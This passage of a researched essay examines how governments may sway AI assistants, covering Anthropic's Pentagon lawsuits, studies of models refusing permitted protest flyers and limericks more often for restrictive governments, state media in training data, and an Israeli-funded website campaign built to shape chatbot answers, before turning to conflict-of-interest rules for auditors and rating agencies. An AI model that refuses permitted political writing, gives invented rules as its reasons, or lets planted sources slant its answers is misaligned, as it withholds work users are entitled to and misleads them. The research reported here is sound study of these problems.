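Anthropic had to sue twice because Hegseth's determination relied on two laws, and Congress assigned challenges under one of them to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | California district court, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on the Pentagon's national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
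| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation by any person, whatever the motive |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Outcome | Designation set aside, with a permanent injunction | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

Lin relied mostly on the government's own words and on the order of events. The usage restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and praised Claude. Nothing in the record mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public. Michael then wrote, in the memo justifying the designation, that the risk had grown because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

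The government replied that it would have reached the same decision if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin found that it had not proved this. She also held that the usual balancing test for contractors did not apply, because a permanent government-wide ban and a boycott by private firms went far beyond managing a contract. At the hearing, the government's lawyer had declined to answer yes or no when Lin asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional.

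The D.C. Circuit's majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech but saw no causal link between that speech and the company's exclusion. Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion as saying that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for its "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential". The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest, since the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law and was not reviewing the president's order to every agency. They still differ on motive, because Lin attributed the punishment to the public argument over the contract and the majority to the refusal itself.

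The majority's view of what counts as a supply chain risk may matter more for other companies. Lin found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a Claude model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." It accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

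If post-training can count as manipulation regardless of the company's motive, the Pentagon could try to bring the same case against other vendors whose models decline lawful requests, perhaps including OpenAI with its safety stack. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned of this in dissent. She argued that Congress was concerned with deceptive sabotage, and that the majority's reading would force Anthropic's replacement to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, similarly argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could turn a security law into a way to coerce vendors.

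A health ministry could not easily use the Pentagon's arguments, because judges gave the military great latitude on the grounds that the subject was military. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed financial harm to one company against court supervision of military technology "during an active military conflict", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A dispute over a hospital leaflet would involve no such military interest to weigh against the company's losses.

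On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by November 20. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its supply chain under the 2018 law, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider measures. Further appeals could change either result.

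### Whether an assistant's answers are speech

Anthropic won in California because of what Amodei and the company had said in public. Lin did not have to decide whether Claude's own answers, or the choices behind them, are protected speech. A company that lost a contract because its assistant wrote unwelcome leaflets would need a court to decide that.

Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that government retaliation against someone for refusing to be complicit isn't necessarily retaliation for speech. The post finds better evidence for Anthropic in the insults, such as Trump's "WOKE COMPANY", because they show that officials disliked what the company expressed. A company would have a much weaker case if an official ended its contract politely.

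Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, proposes a different argument, based on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023). In that case the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not require a web designer to create wedding websites expressing a message she opposed. An AI company could similarly argue that a government was forcing it to create expression by demanding that its model write, or stop writing, certain things. The comparison is closest when staff deliberately choose the model's behavior. People write a behavior policy, and training a model to follow it resembles an editor instructing reporters. A refusal that arises by accident in training is harder to describe as anyone's message.

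Courts have so far been cautious about treating AI output as protected speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a social media company engages in expression when it compiles and curates other people's posts under its own standards. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that the answer might differ if the company left those judgments to an AI. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's death. An AI company can make a respectable argument that its assistant's output is protected speech, but it can't assume it has the protection that El Nuevo Día had.

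All these cases also began with someone who resisted and sued. A company that changes its assistant because it fears losing a contract has little reason to sue, and the law gives the public almost no way to discover the change.

### Europe's rule on state advertising

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, writes that the fight could not have taken this shape in Europe. Article 25 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied in the European Union since August 2025, addresses governments' use of spending to reward and punish the press. American law mostly leaves this to lawsuits after the event.

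Under this article, public bodies must award state advertising through open procedures, using transparent, objective, proportionate and non-discriminatory criteria that they publish in advance. Member states must try to spread their yearly advertising among a wide range of outlets. Each public body must publish every year whom it paid for advertising and how much, including the total for each business group. A national authority monitors the spending and reports on it.

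Article 25 covers companies that a government controls, so it would have applied to the Hungarian state lottery's ads in Metropol. It covers online platforms as well as traditional media. It requires governments to publish the kind of figures that researchers in Argentina could get only through an NGO's request. Publishing them makes favoritism easier to see, but officials can still write criteria that suit a friendly newspaper, and the article itself sets no fine for doing so.

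Article 25 probably doesn't cover ads in an ordinary AI assistant. EU law defines an online platform as a service that stores information at a user's request and disseminates it to the public, whereas an assistant answers one person in private. EU law treats search engines as a separate category, which Article 25 doesn't mention. An assistant doesn't fit easily under "media service" either, because a media service provides programs or press publications under someone's editorial responsibility. The question is mostly theoretical for ChatGPT for now, since OpenAI accepts no government advertising.

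Article 25 also applies its rules on fair criteria to "supply or service contracts" with media companies and providers of online platforms, which include Google because it owns YouTube. Read literally, the article would cover a ministry's purchase of chatbot licenses from Google but probably not from Anthropic. Lawmakers probably didn't intend this distinction. It would change little in practice, because the article leaves the EU's ordinary purchasing rules in place, and those already require fair procedures for most large contracts.

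The annual publication duty in Article 25 covers only advertising. A European health ministry that bought $50,000 of ads on YouTube would have to publish Google's name and the amount spent, but Article 25 would not require it to report a $5 million chatbot contract.

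## Do assistants treat some governments more gently, and is money the cause?

Tests by several research teams show that language models are gentler with some governments than with others. However, the governments they treat most gently are not the ones known to pay AI companies the most.

### The Oversight Board's test

The broadest test is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board's 20 experts rule on what people may post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta funds the Board through a trust that Meta doesn't control. One of the models tested was Meta's, though the Board says Meta had no role in the research.

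In March 2026 the Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI with seven requests about ten jurisdictions. It calls Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey restrictive because they actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities. It calls Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States permissive because they have no such laws or hardly enforce them. The Board made each request about four targets in each jurisdiction: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or party, and the government as a whole. It sent every combination to each model five times, for a total of 14,000 requests. Technical failures reduced the number of responses to 13,524.

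Two of the seven requests were for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The models refused 14 percent of these for permissive jurisdictions and 34 percent for restrictive ones. Three more were for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether a leader had done a good job, and the models refused 41 percent of them in both groups. The last two were for an argument justifying violence against the target and a limerick depicting or endorsing it. The models refused 94 percent of those for permissive jurisdictions and 92 percent for restrictive ones. The models therefore refused more often for restrictive governments only when the user wanted help criticizing the government.

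The Board also fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences among the language models, jurisdictions and targets. The estimated odds of refusing critical material (refusals divided by completed requests) were 8.6 times as high for a restrictive jurisdiction. The sample was small, at ten jurisdictions, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2.8 to 27, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

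All requests were in English and came from Australia. The researchers used developer interfaces with a short system prompt telling the model to follow instructions, and they switched off the cloud providers' extra filters, so the results mostly reflect training. A public assistant has its own system prompt and filters, which could make it stricter or more lenient.

The average hides large differences between models. The table gives refusal rates for flyers and limericks, each based on up to 200 requests.

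| Model | Permissive | Restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 refused nearly a quarter of the requests in both groups, so one refused leaflet is weak evidence that a model favors a particular government. The companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

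The Board counted a flyer as a refusal if it praised the target or stayed neutral. A flyer with one mild complaint would have counted as a success, so the study could have missed the kind of slant that Di Tella and Franceschelli found in Argentine newspapers. The Board's figures for Taiwan also need care, because one table lists a 25 percent refusal rate for Gemini 3 Flash there, but the Board writes that the model refused no critical material.

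### State media in the training data

In some countries the government writes or controls much of the web text that models learn from. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) used six linked studies to trace how this affects a model's answers.

The researchers first examined the roughly 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset. They looked for long overlaps with news articles that China's Publicity Department had scripted or that Xuexi Qiangguo, an app for official news and ideology, had distributed. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent, which is 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning political leaders and institutions, 3 to 24 percent matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12 percent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so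 a company that blocked those sites would still train on most of the copied text.

Companies keep their training data secret, so the team tested whether commercial models had memorized the material. They took 20-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles and gave each model the first ten words. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the dataset.

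The next study tested whether training on state-controlled news makes a model's answers more favorable to China's government. The researchers further trained copies of Llama 2, an open-weight model with little Chinese in its original training data, on three kinds of text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and a random sample of other Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave more favorable answers about the government than the original did in nearly 80 percent of comparisons. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favorable, but less so. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the copy trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country.

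The researchers acknowledge in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that this experiment probably exaggerates the effect in commercial models, because text added late in training influences a model more. They therefore looked for signs of the same influence in products people use. They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and in English, translated the answers into one language, and had nine research assistants pick the more favorable answer in each pair without knowing which was which. The research assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 percent of the time on questions about China, and about half the time, as expected by chance, on other subjects.

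Finally, the team compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of a language's speakers. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models' answers in its language favored its rulers, compared with their answers in English. In countries with a free press, the difference was small or reversed, which suggests that the pattern doesn't arise simply because people write more kindly about their own country. Messing, a coauthor, later repeated the test on newer models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favorable answers, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

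This can all happen without any money reaching an AI company, and the governments may not have intended it. The researchers have no evidence that governments controlled their media to influence AI models, though they expect some governments to try.

### What Chinese law asks of Chinese developers

In China the government regulates the models directly. Rules from 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overturn the socialist system or harms the nation's image. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before releasing it.

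Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, in 100 separate conversations each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The five models from outside China refused between 0 and 2.8 percent. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter and generally more often wrong. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons technology.

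Chinese companies train on more censored text, which could explain some of this. If this were the main cause, the language of the question should matter a great deal, but Pan and Xu found that it mattered much less than the developer's country. The gap was also much smaller on the 30 questions about less sensitive topics, where a general difference in quality or company goals should have appeared too. ChatGLM, which had the lowest refusal rate of the four, is based on a version from before the rules took effect, but the real reason may be that it came out of academia. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison can't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

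A Chinese developer that fails the assessment loses its home market, so obeying the law also protects its income. This gives the Chinese government more leverage than any customer with a contract to renew. In the Oversight Board's test, all 60 of DeepSeek-V3's usable opinions on Chinese authorities were favorable. DeepSeek-R1's opinions were favorable to China 84 percent of the time and to Turkey 2 percent of the time, so it did not treat every government favorably.

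Differences by country of origin extend beyond China. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people and measured how positive the descriptions were. The results varied with the developer's region and the language of the prompt, and also among American models, mainly on progressive values.

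### Which causes fit the refusals

The American models that Pan and Xu tested answered nearly every question about Chinese politics, including questions about dissidents. But the models the Board tested refused 45 percent of requests for flyers and limericks about China, according to the Board's report as cited in *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026). The two studies used different models, but together they suggest that American models readily give facts about a repressive government and are much less likely to help someone campaign against it.

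The Board's requests about named leaders allow a closer look. The table shows how many of five protest flyers each model refused to write.

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| King Sihamoni, Cambodia | not given | 5 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
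| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump, United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III, United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 0 |

**Training data.** If models had absorbed propaganda, their answers should favor the governments that produced it, and in English they mostly don't. Whenever Llama 4 Maverick gave an opinion on whether to support an authority in a restrictive jurisdiction, it answered no, usually citing human rights. It still refused 30 percent of the requests for critical material about the same places. But ordinary news could teach a model to refuse. A model trained on many reports of Thais going to prison for insulting their king may learn to treat such insults as forbidden, even if its training data contained no royal propaganda.

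Training data also does not easily explain why Gemini 3 Pro refused 30 percent of the restrictive requests and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Google probably used much of the same text for both, so the difference more likely comes from post-training. The Board similarly suspects that the weaker tendencies come from training data and the consistent ones from post-training.

Local law is one possible explanation for gentler treatment. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning about the Thai and Cambodian monarchs nearly always mentioned criminal penalties or lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting a monarch. The six companies also tell users not to break local laws, and a model could learn to apply that rule too widely. But Turkey enforces its laws against insulting the authorities, and neither Gemini 3 Pro nor Llama 4 Maverick refused any flyers about Erdoğan. Taiwan has no comparable enforcement, yet Claude Sonnet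 4 refused four out of five flyers about its president. The Board found unusually high refusal rates for Taiwan in several models, which looks more like a reaction to a controversial subject than obedience to a law.

Users' safety is one possible explanation, because a flyer against the Saudi crown prince could get the person who hands it out arrested. The models refused to write flyers more often than limericks, which fits this explanation because people take flyers to protests. When the models advised against protesting, they also mentioned "risk" more often for restrictive governments (57 percent of 232 answers) than for permissive ones (12 percent of 145).

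The Board worries that these refusals would also affect a demonstrator in Brisbane, who can legally criticize China. Its test can't quite show this, because the flyer request began by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned, and nothing in it suggested the user was elsewhere. Someone who mentioned living in Brisbane might have gotten the flyer. But caution can't explain the refusals about Taiwan, and a company that cared about a Saudi protester's safety could have its assistant add a warning and leave the decision to the protester.

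**Company policy.** Several models explained a refusal by citing a rule against criticizing any world leader. Claude Sonnet 4 did this for Erdoğan but wrote all five flyers about Trump. The Board found no sign that such rules exist, and a model's account of its own reasons is unreliable. The refusals to give opinions look more like deliberate policy, because most models treated permissive and restrictive governments alike. Anthropic, for example, says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed. The uneven results for the flyers could come from a vaguer habit learned in post-training, such as avoiding sensitive political material, without anyone choosing which leaders to protect. Nicolas Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the research, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checking by the companies could explain many of the effects.

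**Revenue.** Money doesn't appear to be the main cause, because the models weren't gentlest with the governments that pay their developers. The United States is the clearest case of a paying government. Anthropic already had its Pentagon agreement and was supplying Claude to civilian agencies when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the Board calls Claude Sonnet 4. The model still wrote every flyer about Trump, and it refused every flyer about Xi, whose country Anthropic doesn't serve. Google also had a Pentagon agreement, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote all five flyers about Trump but none about the king of Cambodia, which is unlikely to be an important customer. Google's income from governments also can't explain why its two models behaved so differently.

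These contrasts have limits, because a company may hope to earn money later from a government that pays it nothing now. Revenue can also depend on a government without coming from it. Meta's social networks are blocked in China, but Chinese companies spend billions of dollars a year advertising on them to customers abroad. So revenue is harder to rule out as a cause of Llama's refusals about Xi than of Claude's. AI companies don't publish full lists of their government customers, and the Board didn't compare refusals with contracts.

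A single month of testing also couldn't detect a change made just before a contract came up for renewal. Money is a poor explanation for the gap between 14 and 34 percent, but a smaller effect on how one company treats one customer could exist without showing up in these numbers. Detecting it would require comparing similar governments that pay different amounts.

The Board's results probably have two causes. Models learn from ordinary text that criticizing certain rulers is dangerous or illegal, and post-training then makes some models much more cautious than others. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash show that a company can remove the gap in refusals, but doing so may make a model more willing to produce violent content. These two models were the most willing to produce it, and when asked to justify violence against officials, Gemini 3 Flash did so 46 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 had almost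 no gap either and refused over 97 percent of the violent requests, but it also refused many harmless flyers and limericks.

### When a government pays someone else

A government can also try to influence an assistant's answers by paying others to publish material for the assistant to find. The best-documented case is Israel's, because US law makes agents of foreign governments disclose their contracts. In September 2025 Brad Parscale, a former Trump campaign manager, registered a $6 million contract for the firm Clock Tower X, according to Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches and ChatGPT* (2025). Israel funded the contract through Havas, a public relations and media company. Responsible Statecraft quoted the contract's promise of "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations".

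The campaign has since grown. In June 2026 Clock Tower X (2026) filed a schedule of payments from Havas of $4.5 million a month from April to October, or $31.5 million in all. Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) puts the whole contract at $46.5 million. Not all of the money is for influencing chatbots. The filing lists the payments as "Digital Advertising" and describes a nationwide campaign against antisemitism in the United States. *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (Cleveland-Stout and Sweet, 2026) reported that some of the money went to companies belonging to Parscale's longtime allies.

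The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* reports that Clock Tower X had set up at least 11 websites. They have names such as Fact Signal and Justorium and look independent, though each carries a notice that the firm runs it for the State of Israel. Parscale confirmed that the aim was to influence search engines and chatbots, and argued that it is ethical to make sure accurate information appears in them. Someone who reads a chatbot's summary of a site won't see the notice unless the chatbot includes it.

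A web page can influence an assistant through training or through search. The firm's sites seem to have little influence through training. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* reported that seven of them appeared 294 times in the July index of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that AI developers use for training. Each crawl covers billions of pages. By comparison, Waight and colleagues matched millions of documents to Chinese state media.

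Influencing answers through search could take far less material, because an assistant that looks up a narrow question may find only a few relevant pages. The evidence is mixed. The Washington Examiner couldn't get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any of Clock Tower X's sites. Parscale's team told the news site Axios that it was "seeing success" but gave no data. Disinformation experts who reviewed Drop Site News's analysis of chatbot answers and training data think the campaign is working. Calcalist describes another Israeli-funded site whose articles have headings people might type into a chatbot, such as "Is there a starvation policy in Gaza?". Politico found that ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service, had cited the site. A citation shows that the assistant found the page, but the assistant may have quoted it only as Israel's position.

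Governments with large news outlets can do this without hiring anyone. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) examined 2,961 citations of domestic outlets by AI systems answering questions in the national languages of 16 countries. State-controlled outlets received 1.65 times as many citations as commercial outlets with the same share of web traffic. They made up 16.7 percent of citations for questions in the national language and 6 percent for questions in English. A broader comparison in the same paper found no significant preference for state media. The difference between languages may arise partly because some languages have few other sources. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a dataset of 118 million state media articles, found that such articles make up as much as 17.8 percent of all web data in Uyghur.

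A firewall between an AI company's sales staff and the people who set its assistant's behavior would stop none of this, because the money for the websites goes to contractors and state broadcasters. Better handling of sources might stop some of it. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that it regularly reviews cases in which Claude shows users low-quality sources and tries to reduce them. In *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026), the machine learning researcher Carlos Carrasco-Farré suggested that developers should avoid treating thousands of copies of one state narrative as thousands of independent voices.

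Developers can't exclude everything that governments publish, since people need official tax forms and flood warnings. Waight and colleagues found signs that public health agencies' vaccination schedules influence models' answers too, which is useful if the schedules are right. So someone at the company has to decide which official sources to trust on which questions, and revenue could influence that decision. Elhusseiny (2025), in *Israel Contracts New Firm To Train ChatGPT To Push Pro-Israel Narratives*, mentions a Drop Site News report that the Israeli prime minister's office made a $45 million advertising deal with Google. Nothing suggests that the deal affected Gemini. But if Google staff wanted to rank an Israeli government website lower in Gemini's sources, they would be acting against an advertiser, and a firewall could keep the advertising department out of that decision.

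## Limits on financial dependence for auditors, rating agencies and state-funded broadcasters

A firewall keeps sales staff away from certain decisions but doesn't reduce the money at stake. Auditors and credit rating agencies are usually paid by the companies they examine, so rules also limit how much they can earn from one client. State-funded broadcasters can't limit their dependence this way, so US law restrains the officials who fund them.

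### Caps on one client's share

A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. The borrower usually pays for the grade, and investors rely on it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) permits this under Rule 17g-5 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021) if the agency discloses the conflict of interest and has written procedures to manage it. But an agency may not issue or maintain a rating requested by a client that supplied 10 percent or more of its net revenue in the last fiscal year. Revenue from services unrelated to ratings counts toward that limit.

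When the SEC adopted the rule in 2007, it called 10 percent a "very high" threshold. It reasoned that a client of that size could exert substantial influence, and that an agency would struggle to stay impartial if it could lose so much income at once. The SEC banned this conflict, although some commenters wanted agencies to manage it instead.

In March 2026 the SEC (2026) refused to exempt Egan-Jones, a smaller rating agency that expected its revenue from one insurance company to exceed the limit because of an unusually large order for ratings. Egan-Jones argued that an exemption would help competition and that the situation was unlikely to recur. The SEC answered that the firm had been subject to the rule since 2007 and already had a diverse business. It was also concerned that Egan-Jones gives most of these ratings only to the client, so other investors can't tell if one is too generous.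 Egan-Jones criticized the decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026).

A fixed percentage limit is easy to enforce because the regulator doesn't have to prove that money changed a rating. In a 2022 settlement, the SEC found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency, had willfully violated such a limit. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

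The limit on revenue from a single client mostly affects small agencies. The SEC gave two growing firms, Kroll and Morningstar, temporary exemptions because only a few companies arranged the commercial mortgage bonds they were rating. The three largest agencies earned 94.7 percent of the industry's revenue in 2012, according to Carrier Management (2013), and few clients could supply a tenth of any one agency's income. They still gave top grades to risky mortgage bonds before the 2008 crisis, for which the official US inquiry blamed them. Capping each client's share does little when many clients want favorable ratings. A similar cap for AI companies would affect a start-up with one ministry contract long before it affected OpenAI.

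The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) has a milder test for auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers. If a client supplies more than 15 percent of an auditor's fees in each of three consecutive years, the auditor must tell the client's audit committee, which oversees the company's accounts. The committee must consider having another auditor review the work. If the share stays above 15 percent, the committee decides whether the auditor can continue, for at most two more years. An American rating agency, by contrast, must stop rating for a client that exceeds its threshold.

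### Other services and staff who change sides

In 2001 the energy company Enron went bankrupt after overstating its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had failed to correct or expose the overstatement. Auditors then often sold consulting to the companies they audited, and by 2000 many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing. An auditor who challenged a client's accounts could lose both kinds of work.

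The EU bans auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, payroll, most tax advice and anything that involves taking part in management decisions. An auditor can sell other services, but after three consecutive years it can earn no more than 70 percent of the average audit fee from them. Poland's audit regulator, PANA, explains in *Limit on audit firm fees according to EU Regulation No. 537/2014* (2026) that the banned services remain banned however small the fee. An auditor that kept a client's books would be checking its own work, even if it charged almost nothing for the bookkeeping.

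Investment banks that publish stock analysis are the closest match to an AI company with government contracts. The companies they analyzed paid them to sell shares and bonds, though not for the analysis itself. Enron paid investment banks $323 million in such fees between 1986 and 2001. Less than a month before it filed for bankruptcy, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed Enron still recommended buying its stock. An AI company that sells licenses to a health ministry while its public assistant answers questions about that ministry has a similar conflict of interest.

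Regulators responded with a settlement that required firewalls between research and investment banking (Silverman and Klein, 2026). Since 2015 an industry rule has required all such firms to have written policies for managing the conflict. In 2014 the SEC similarly barred rating agencies from issuing a rating if anyone who helped determine it also took part in sales or marketing, though small agencies can seek an exemption.

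Auditors must also rotate. In the EU, the partners in charge of an audit have to leave it after seven years and stay away for three, and the client normally has to change audit firms after ten. In the United States, the lead partner has to rotate after five years. This is meant to keep partners from becoming too friendly with a client's managers, although each replacement starts out knowing less about the business. The EU tries to limit that loss of knowledge by having the old auditor hand over a file to the new one.

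Cooling-off periods address the conflict of interest auditors face when they hope to work for a client. In the EU, an audit partner must wait two years before taking a senior management post at a listed company they audited. In the United States, members of the audit team must wait a year before taking certain senior finance jobs at the client. If a rating agency's analyst leaves for a company the analyst rated, the agency must instead review the analyst's past work and correct any rating that the conflict influenced.

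The American rules bar a rating agency and its analysts from owning securities of a company they rate, but exempt the bonds of sovereign nations. The exemption is practical because people hold government bonds in ordinary savings, but it makes the ownership rule weakest when the client is a state.

### Whether it matters who pays

From 1971 to mid-1974, the American rating agency Moody's charged bond issuers, while another, Standard & Poor's, charged investors. Standard & Poor's then began charging issuers too. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this difference to test whether the payer matters, comparing the two agencies' ratings of 797 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

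While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers in 1974, it raised its ratings and the gap disappeared. It raised them only where it had more temptation to do so, because the issuer was likely to pay higher fees or had weaker credit. Comparing two ratings of the same bond rules out many other explanations, but a higher rating isn't necessarily wrong, and the economy also changed a great deal in 1974.

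This supports limiting what clients pay, but it doesn't show that a 10 percent cap is enough, since most issuers account for only a small part of a large agency's business. The conflict also appears to have persisted after the later rules. GlobalCapital's undated article *SEC Cites Compliance Concerns At Credit Raters* reports that one agency delayed downgrading several complex bond deals to give the issuers time to restructure them. An agency can therefore favor a client without publishing a false grade. Similarly, an AI company could help a ministry by delaying a correction to its assistant until after an election.

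### When disclosure makes advice worse

A cheaper remedy is to disclose the conflict and let people judge for themselves. An assistant could note in any answer about the health ministry that the ministry is a customer. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this idea with jars of coins.

The 147 participants, all students, were either estimators or advisors. Estimators guessed how much money was in each of six jars, which held $18.16 on average. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisors could examine the jars closely and sent each estimator a suggested value. Some advisors earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and the experimenters told only half of these advisors' estimators about that incentive.

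| | Advisor paid for accuracy | Advisor paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Advisor paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisors inflated their suggestions by about $7 above their own private estimates when their conflict was disclosed, compared with about $3 when it was secret. Estimators seem to have discounted the advice somewhat more under disclosure, but not enough to offset the added exaggeration. Their average estimate was almost exactly right, but individual guesses varied more and the typical error was larger. Their earnings also fell, though the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

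Cain and colleagues give two reasons why an advisor might exaggerate more after disclosure. The advisor may strategically inflate the advice because they expect the listener to discount it. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect called moral licensing.

The coin experiment was flawed because people generally guessed too low, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth. Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, therefore describes a second experiment with 261 people, using the sale prices of real houses. Advisors with honest incentives suggested an average of about $204,000, compared with $236,137 for those with a secret conflict and $255,394 for those with a disclosed one. Estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict.

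Even an explicit warning may not help much. In another study in the dissertation, 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a figure that was 50 percent too high or too low. Telling them that someone had chosen the figure to mislead them made no significant difference to their answers. Even if the woman with the hospital leaflet learned that the ministry was a customer, she still wouldn't know which argument the assistant had left out.

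Disclosure can also make people feel obliged to follow bad advice. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which advisors recommended the worse of two prize draws. Without disclosure, 52 percent of people took the advice. When the advisor disclosed a personal interest, 81 percent took it, although they trusted it less. They felt uncomfortable implying, by refusing, that the advisor was corrupt. This pressure was much weaker when an outside source revealed the conflict privately. The pressure is probably weak with a chatbot too, since few people worry about insulting one.

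Disclosure had better results when advisors could refuse the conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, had advisors help people estimate the number of filled dots in a grid. In the first experiment, the advisors couldn't avoid the conflict, and disclosure again made their advice worse. In the second, they could choose between being paid for accuracy and being paid for a high estimate. The share who chose the conflict was 63 percent when they didn't have to disclose it and 33 percent when they did. With disclosure, the advice was on average 8 dots too high instead of 62, and the people they advised earned more.

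An AI company can also refuse a contract term, so having to publish its contract terms might stop it from accepting a bad one. That would help the public even if no user read the contract. A note beside each answer would come too late to affect that decision, and it might reassure staff that users had received fair warning.

Evidence from medicine on the effects of disclosure is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research that found a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drugs. A federal law on drug companies' payments to doctors hardly changed the average payment, and companies paid more money to fewer doctors. In states that published payments, doctors who had accepted less than $100 received less afterward, but those who had accepted more than that saw their payments rise. Disclosure may therefore deter people with little to gain while leaving the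 largest conflicts of interest in place.

### A broadcaster that depends on the government

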